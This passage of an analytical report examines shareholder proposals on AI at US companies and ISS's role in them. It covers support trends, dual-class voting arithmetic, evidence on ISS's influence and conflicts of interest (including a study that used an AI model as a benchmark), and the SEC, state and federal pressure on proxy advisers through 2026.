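| Amazon, 2024 | New board committee on AI and human rights | Against | – | Among the lowest |
| Alphabet, 2024 | Add AI to a committee's charter | – | – | Among the lowest |

Several of the requests for reports on specific risks had been made before. By 2024, Harrington Investments had been asking Amazon for an independent report on the human rights risks of its facial recognition technology for six years. The American Baptist Home Mission Society had been asking Amazon to study whether customers could use its products for mass surveillance for five years. At Meta, Mercy Investment Services had filed three times for a report on targeted advertising. These proponents were concerned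 about AI well before boards generally discussed it, but none of these proposals had won a majority.

The similar rates of support from ISS (six out of seven, or 86%) and Glass Lewis (17 out of 20, or 85%) do not show that the two firms were equally favorable. Even if the seven proposals were all among the 20 that reached a vote, ISS's advice on the other 13 is missing, so its true rate of support could be anywhere from 30% to 95%. The seven may also be unrepresentative, because proponents have more reason to publicise ISS's support than its opposition, although companies have the opposite incentive.

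### What the totals hide at Alphabet and Meta

Support of 10% to 20% can reflect more backing from outside shareholders at Alphabet and Meta, whose founders hold dual-class shares, than at Amazon, where ownership is more dispersed. If the founders vote against a proposal, support among outside shareholders equals total support divided by the fraction of votes that outside shareholders cast.

If Alphabet's founders hold about 51% of the votes, outsiders hold 49%. Total support of 10% would then mean that about 20% of the outside votes were in favor (10 ÷ 49), and total support of 20% would mean about 41%. Some outside shareholders do not vote, which raises the founders' share of the votes cast. If outsiders cast only 85% of their votes, the range becomes 22% to 44%. At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes, the same totals would mean that between 26% and 51% of outside votes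 were in favor, assuming that everyone voted and that no other insiders held significant stakes.

A proposal near the top of that band may therefore have had about as much outside support at Alphabet as the AFL-CIO's had at Netflix, though the headline result would look like a clear defeat. Paramount is a more extreme case. In 2024, New York City's pension funds asked it to report on its use of AI, its ethical guidelines and the board's role, much as the AFL-CIO had asked other companies. The proposal received the lowest support of any in the FTI review. One shareholder held 77% of Paramount's shares, so the proposal could not have received more than 23% without that shareholder's support.

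Some shareholders want companies to publish voting results separately for each class of shares. This would make such estimates unnecessary where insiders own most of one class. Seven such proposals were on US ballots in the first half of 2026, and they averaged 17.3% support. Mishra suggests that investors may see no need for the disclosure where they can calculate the results themselves, or may not yet have a policy on this new type of proposal.

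### Support for AI proposals from 2022 to 2026

ISS's own statistics show falling support, though they use a broad definition of an AI proposal. For 2022 to 2025, Hong included proposals that mentioned AI and proposals at companies where AI is a substantial part of the business strategy, so a climate proposal at a large cloud company could qualify. Most of the proposals concerned social questions such as child safety, surveillance, the use of personal data and effects on workers, while a few each year concerned board oversight or the environment.

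Average support within that group declined, as it did for social and environmental proposals generally. Hong found that the decline was smaller for AI proposals, except for the few that focused on the environment. AI proposals also continued to reach a vote in 2025, when new SEC staff guidance contributed to a sharp fall in the number of social and environmental proposals that did.

According to Mishra, shareholders had filed 18 AI proposals by June 30, 2026, of which 13 appeared on ballots after withdrawals and omissions. Average support was 7.8%, down from 10.4% at a similar point in 2025. The topics included data centers, privacy, misinformation and workforce composition.

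| Proposals at US companies | Average support, first half of 2025 | Average support, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 10.4% | 7.8% |
| All social and environmental | 10.6% | 9.7% |
| Social and environmental, excluding "anti-ESG" | 14.3% | 15.2% |
| Climate | 12.1% | 18.2% |

"Anti-ESG" proposals, which oppose companies' diversity or climate programs, averaged only about 1.6% support in 2026. Excluding them, ISS found that support for the remaining social and environmental proposals rose slightly while support for AI proposals fell. A general retreat by investors therefore does not fully explain the drop in support for AI proposals.

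The decline also doesn't show that investors have lost interest in AI, because an average of 13 results depends heavily on which companies and requests are on the ballot. If one of the 13 had received Netflix's 43.3% instead of the average, the mean for 2026 would have been 10.5%, with no decline. Proposals at dual-class companies also lower the average, regardless of how outside shareholders vote. A fairer comparison would follow the same request at the same company from year to year, and separate requests for a general report on AI, which did best in 2024, from those about a single risk.

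## How much ISS influences boards, and the criticism and legal pressure it faces

ISS can affect how companies govern AI by changing how investors vote or by giving boards a reason to act before a vote. The effect on votes is easier to measure, but the main evidence on it comes from ballot items other than AI proposals.

### Votes with and against ISS's advice

In *Staying Alive*, Carter, Carlock and colleagues at Teneo, a consultancy that advises companies, concluded that ISS's influence had not waned. They compared votes at S&P 500 annual meetings in the first half of 2026. ISS backed 13% of proposals on social questions, the category into which most AI proposals fall, down from 15% in 2025 and 46% in both 2023 and 2024. Average support for the social proposals that ISS backed in 2026 was 24 percentage points higher than for those it opposed, up from a gap of 18 points a year earlier.

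The 24 points don't measure the effect of ISS's advice, because ISS and investors read the same proposals, and both are likely to favor a modest request at a company that discloses little. ISS also surveys investors before it revises its policies, so its advice partly follows their views.

The gap can grow even when ISS has no influence. Suppose investors make up their own minds about ten proposals, and support is 5% for five of them and 10%, 10%, 15%, 20% and 40% for the rest. If ISS backs the five most popular, they average 19% and the others 5%, a gap of 14 points. If ISS backs only the most popular one, the gap is 31 points, although no investor has changed a vote.

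Teneo's other results fit this explanation. The gap widened where ISS opposed management less often and narrowed where it did so more often.

| Ballot item | ISS opposed management, 2025 | ISS opposed management, 2026 | Gap in support, 2025 | Gap in support, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive pay | 9.2% | 8.3% | 26 points | 28 points |
| Social proposals | 15% | 13% | 18 points | 24 points |
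| Governance proposals | 55% | 66% | 35 points | 23 points |
| Uncontested directors | 2.5% | 3% | 13.3 points | 12.6 points |

Teneo did not report AI proposals separately. According to ISS's own data, the 13 AI proposals on US ballots in the first half of 2026 averaged 7.8% support. If the ones ISS backed averaged at least 24%, ISS could have backed no more than four.

In *The Role of Proxy Advisory Firms* (2016), Malenko and Shen estimated that a negative ISS recommendation reduced shareholder support for executive pay by about 25 percentage points. In 2010 and 2011, ISS looked more closely at executive pay at companies whose shareholder returns fell below a cutoff. Companies just below the cutoff closely resembled those just above it, but ISS was more likely to recommend voting against executive pay at the companies below. Malenko and Shen compared the two groups to isolate the effect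 of the recommendation.

That is strong evidence that ISS moved votes, but it is more than a decade old and concerns pay, not AI. Most shareholders normally approve executive pay, so ISS's opposition can greatly reduce that support. On an AI proposal, by contrast, ISS would have to persuade investors to vote for something that most of them reject.

### Promises made before a vote

In 2024, proponents withdrew AI proposals at three companies that promised to disclose more. Comcast and Disney reached agreements with the AFL-CIO. At UnitedHealth Group, the proponent was the Shareholder Association for Research and Education (SHARE), which had asked the company to disclose more about how it used and oversaw AI. SHARE announced in March that UnitedHealth would report on its ethical guidelines, governance structures, limits and complaints process for AI. Cavé and colleagues found that the company's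 sustainability report that May included a section on responsible AI, which detailed its governance structure and an independent assessment.

Once the proponents withdrew these proposals, ISS did not have to advise on them, so any influence it had must have come from what the companies expected. They may have expected ISS to support the request, since it backed six of the seven AI proposals from that period for which its advice is known. Cavé and colleagues think it plausible that the companies anticipated demand from shareholders, given high support for similar proposals elsewhere. ISS may have contributed to that demand, but the companies could also have wanted to avoid a public dispute. Disney had another reason to settle, because the SEC had already refused to let it exclude the proposal.

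It is also hard to attribute the growth in disclosure to ISS's counts. ISS-Corporate began publishing them in 2024, at most a few months before most large companies filed that year's proxy statements, which already showed a steep rise in explicit board oversight. The counts could have contributed more to the rise in 2025, when companies could see how they compared with their peers. But by then Glass Lewis had added AI oversight to its guidelines and companies were using more AI, both of which could also have increased disclosure. A better test would compare companies that ISS had begun to score on AI oversight with similar companies it had not yet scored.

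### Selling advice to the companies it judges

Critics have long argued that ISS may treat companies more leniently if they buy, or might buy, services from ISS-Corporate. ISS responds by citing its published guidelines and the firewall between the two businesses. Its institutional clients can see who ISS-Corporate's customers are, but academics and the public cannot easily find out.

*Beyond Bias* (Lee and Souther, 2026) describes an indirect test for a conflict of interest by Li (2016). He studied what happened when Glass Lewis, which then sold no consulting, started to cover a company that ISS already covered, and found that ISS became more critical of management. This is consistent with ISS having been too lenient when it had no competitor to expose it, but competition might also have made ISS more careful for reasons unrelated to consulting.

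Lee and Souther ran a more direct test by having an AI model apply ISS's guidelines. They gave Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct the text of each shareholder proposal, the proponent's argument, the board's reply and the relevant ISS guideline, and asked it to vote for or against. In a summary for the European Corporate Governance Institute, they put the sample at more than 5,000 proposals from 2009 to 2021. Because the model has no consulting revenue to protect, they treat its answers as a benchmark for what ISS would recommend if it followed its published rules.

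The model's output matched ISS's recommendations on 75% of proposals with the guideline and 71.7% without it, so the guideline added only about three points. Agreement was highest where the guidelines were most prescriptive and lowest where ISS decided case by case. Case-by-case rules grew from less than 15% of the guidelines in the early years to nearly 45% by 2021. But in several early years ISS also appeared to depart from rules that called for support without exceptions.

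Lee and Souther then looked at companies that disclosed hiring an outside governance consultant. At these companies, the model was significantly more likely to recommend a vote for a proposal while ISS recommended a vote against it. Since boards oppose nearly all shareholder proposals, ISS's advice favored management more than the model's recommendations, which were based on the guidelines.

Lee and Souther say they cannot establish the cause, so this does not show that companies bought better advice from ISS. Companies rarely name their consultants, who may have no connection with ISS. A consultant might help a company write a better reply or correct an analyst's mistake. Companies that hire consultants may also differ from others in ways that affect ISS's advice.

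The benchmark is limited because ISS's analysts can look up a company's fines, lawsuits and peers, while the model had only the guideline and the arguments on the ballot. Some disagreements may therefore reflect information that only ISS had. Lee and Souther also found that the model's votes helped predict shareholder support, and later environmental and social incidents at the company, even after they accounted for ISS's advice. But Meta released the model after these votes and incidents, so its training data may have included some of the outcomes.

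The sample ends before AI proposals became common, but the study's findings on case-by-case rules are the most relevant to them. ISS judges most AI proposals under a general test with eight unweighted factors, so an outsider can't easily tell a biased recommendation from a reasonable judgment.

### Market power, politics and retreat

ISS and Glass Lewis together control more than 90% of the US market for proxy advice, according to the Justice Department, which says this gives them tremendous influence over corporate governance. ISS did not immediately respond when Godoy sought comment for Reuters in August 2026, but it has said more generally that clients set their own standards, often through custom policies. Both claims can be true, because a firm can dominate the supply of research and voting services without deciding how its customers vote. However, roughly 25% of mutual funds leave their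 voting entirely to ISS's recommendations, according to ECGI's summary of Lee and Souther's work.

The political criticism comes mainly from Republicans. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) accuses proxy advisers of putting "radical political agendas" ahead of investors' returns. ISS says its benchmark policy reflects clients' views, and it sells separate policies to those who want a different emphasis. When the SEC demanded its clients' voting records, ISS defended their votes as protected speech. The benchmark policy's general test is whether a proposal is likely to protect or enhance shareholder value, but the policy's wording doesn't show whether ISS applied the test well. To prove its case, either side would need evidence of how ISS's advice affected returns.

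Other critics accuse ISS of giving in to this pressure. Bloomberg Government's *Proxy Advisor ISS Retreats From Blanket ESG Voting Policy* (2025) links the end of ISS's default support for climate and diversity disclosure to pressure from the Trump administration and other Republicans. ISS attributes the change to client feedback, among other reasons.

Teneo's figures complicate both accounts. ISS's support for social proposals fell from 46% in 2024 to 15% in 2025. ISS announced the new policy only afterward, in November 2025, and the president's order followed in December, so the formal change cannot have caused the fall. But Republican pressure began earlier, with letters from a House committee in August 2023. The proposals also changed from year to year, so ISS may have become stricter or faced weaker proposals. Carter and colleagues think ISS's more selective approach probably reflects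 the political and regulatory environment.

### Legal and political pressure since 2025

**Excluding proposals.** In November 2025, the SEC's staff stopped reviewing most companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals, but they still considered arguments based on state law. They ended that exception on August 14, 2026, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026). Keel, May and colleagues report in *SEC Completes Its Exit from Rule 14a-8 Review* that the staff also stopped issuing letters saying they would not object to an exclusion. In 2024, the AFL-CIO could rely on the SEC to reject Apple's and Disney's objections to its AI proposals, but a proponent in the same position now has to persuade the company or sue.

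On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Protecting American Investors From Foreign-Owned and Politically-Motivated Proxy Advisors* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order that names both ISS and Glass Lewis. It told the SEC to review its rules on proxy advisers and shareholder proposals, and to revise or rescind them where appropriate. It also directed the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Labor to increase their oversight (Huber, Rosemergy and colleagues, *President Trump Issues Executive Order Targeting Proxy Advisors*, 2025). One of the order's main targets is advice on environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, and ISS treats AI proposals as social and environmental proposals. The order did not itself remove AI proposals from ballots or forbid ISS to support them.

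Florida sued ISS in November 2025, and Texas, Nebraska, Iowa and West Virginia have also brought antitrust or consumer protection cases against it. The states accuse ISS of promoting sustainability goals over investors' returns. The courts had not ruled on the allegations when Morrison Foerster's *DOJ Withdraws 1987 ISS Business Review Letter, Thereby Signaling Continued Proxy-Advisor Scrutiny* (2026) reviewed the cases in August 2026.

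At least thirteen states have proposed or enacted laws on proxy advisers, according to *DOJ Withdraws Antitrust Guidance for Proxy Advisory Industry* by Waldman, Lesnick and colleagues. A Texas law requires advisers to disclose when they base advice on ESG factors. Gibson Dunn's *Texas Court Blocks Enforcement of New Texas Proxy Advisor Law* (2025) reports that a federal judge blocked the state from enforcing it against ISS and Glass Lewis three days before it was to take effect. Texas appealed, and in January 2026 ISS was still seeking a ruling on whether the law was constitutional, according to Law360's *Institutional Shareholder Services Inc. v. Paxton*.

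Kansas went further by imposing requirements on advice that goes against management. A federal judge blocked that law too, as Law360's *Kan. Proxy Adviser Law Blocked For Viewpoint Discrimination* reports. Boards usually oppose AI proposals, so a law like Kansas's would make it harder for ISS to support one than to oppose it.

On August 5, 2026, the Justice Department withdrew a letter it had sent ISS in 1987. In the letter, the department said it had no current intention of challenging the new firm under antitrust law. It assumed that ISS would advise only on voting and corporate governance, not on companies' operations or business activities. When it withdrew the letter, the department said that ISS's consulting services no longer fit that description and that the concentration of the market raised significant competition concerns.

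Morrison Foerster point out that the withdrawal is not an enforcement action, and the department said that investors may lawfully vote on a proxy adviser's recommendation. The withdrawal therefore does not directly affect AI proposals. But the old distinction between governance and operations could matter if the department ever brought a case, because a request for the board to oversee AI is plainly about governance, while a request to limit how a company uses AI is closer to its operations.

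The SEC's move in September 2026 to rescind Rule 14a-8 is the most serious threat to shareholder proposals on AI. Without the rule, companies would have no federal duty to print a shareholder's proposal, and disputes would move to the states where companies are incorporated, Ballotpedia explains. SEC Chairman Paul Atkins believes the rule may exceed the agency's authority and intrude on state law. The SEC also planned to amend Rule 14a-4, which covers proxy solicitation, according to ESG Dive.

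The advocacy group Better Markets told the SEC that decades of court rulings support the rule, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Investor advocates say SEC ignores courts* (2026). *SEC shareholder proposal changes* (Webb and Gambetta, 2026) reports that litigation could pause the rescission and that some in the market fear a "race to bottom" between states. On December 1, McRitchie was still preparing shareholders to lobby Congress against the rescission.

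If the SEC succeeds, ISS may have few shareholder proposals on AI to judge. The unions, religious investors and small funds that file most of them could still negotiate with companies or campaign against directors. They might also be able to solicit votes with their own materials, but that would cost far more than sending a resolution to the company. ISS's rules on electing directors would then matter more, and those rules set no minimum standard for AI oversight.

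The SEC began examining ISS in March 2026 and issued a subpoena on July 21. On September 4 it asked a federal court in Pennsylvania to enforce the subpoena, saying ISS had refused to hand over all the records. The SEC (2026) says it wants to check whether ISS complies with securities law and has not concluded that anyone broke it. The records cover four years and include clients' identities and votes, according to Insurance Journal's *SEC Seeks Court Order for ISS Client Data Sought in ESG Probe* (2026). The SEC argues that it has the authority to examine whether ISS harms its clients by letting political aims drive its advice.

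ISS told the court on September 18 that the SEC's demand was unconstitutional. According to ISS STOXX's *ISS Challenges Unconstitutional SEC Request for Client Voting Information* (2026), ISS would have to hand over millions of lines of data on clients' votes, and it fears that the government could retaliate against clients for how they voted. Law360's *Judge Seems Unswayed By Fears SEC Seeks 'Enemies List'* reports that by the end of October the judge had held a hearing and appeared reluctant to block the subpoena. Press coverage through early December does not mention a ruling.

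An order to comply would not change the rules for AI proposals, but it could make some investors less willing to support those proposals. Mutual funds already have to publish their votes each year, so the order would affect them less than clients whose votes are private.

### Moving away from a single recommendation

Investors and proxy advisers have started to rely less on standard advice. J.P. Morgan and Wells Fargo have adopted voting tools that use AI, according to Carter and colleagues. ISS now offers Gov360, which provides its research without voting recommendations. In October 2025, Glass Lewis announced that in 2027 it would stop giving advice based on a single benchmark policy and instead help clients vote according to their own views. On December 2, 2026, Newsroom America reported new SEC guidance reminding investment advisers of their responsibilities when they vote for clients.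 The guidance may encourage more of them to make their own decisions.

Sponsors of AI proposals would then have to persuade many investors separately, where one favorable recommendation used to reach a large number of them. Glass Lewis's provision on AI oversight is part of its benchmark guidelines, so clients might have to choose to keep it. Researchers would also find it harder to say whether a proxy adviser had "backed" a proposal, since different clients could receive different advice or none. Investors that use their own AI tools will still have to decide how much disclosure is enough, a judgment that ISS's case-by-case policy now leaves to its analysts.
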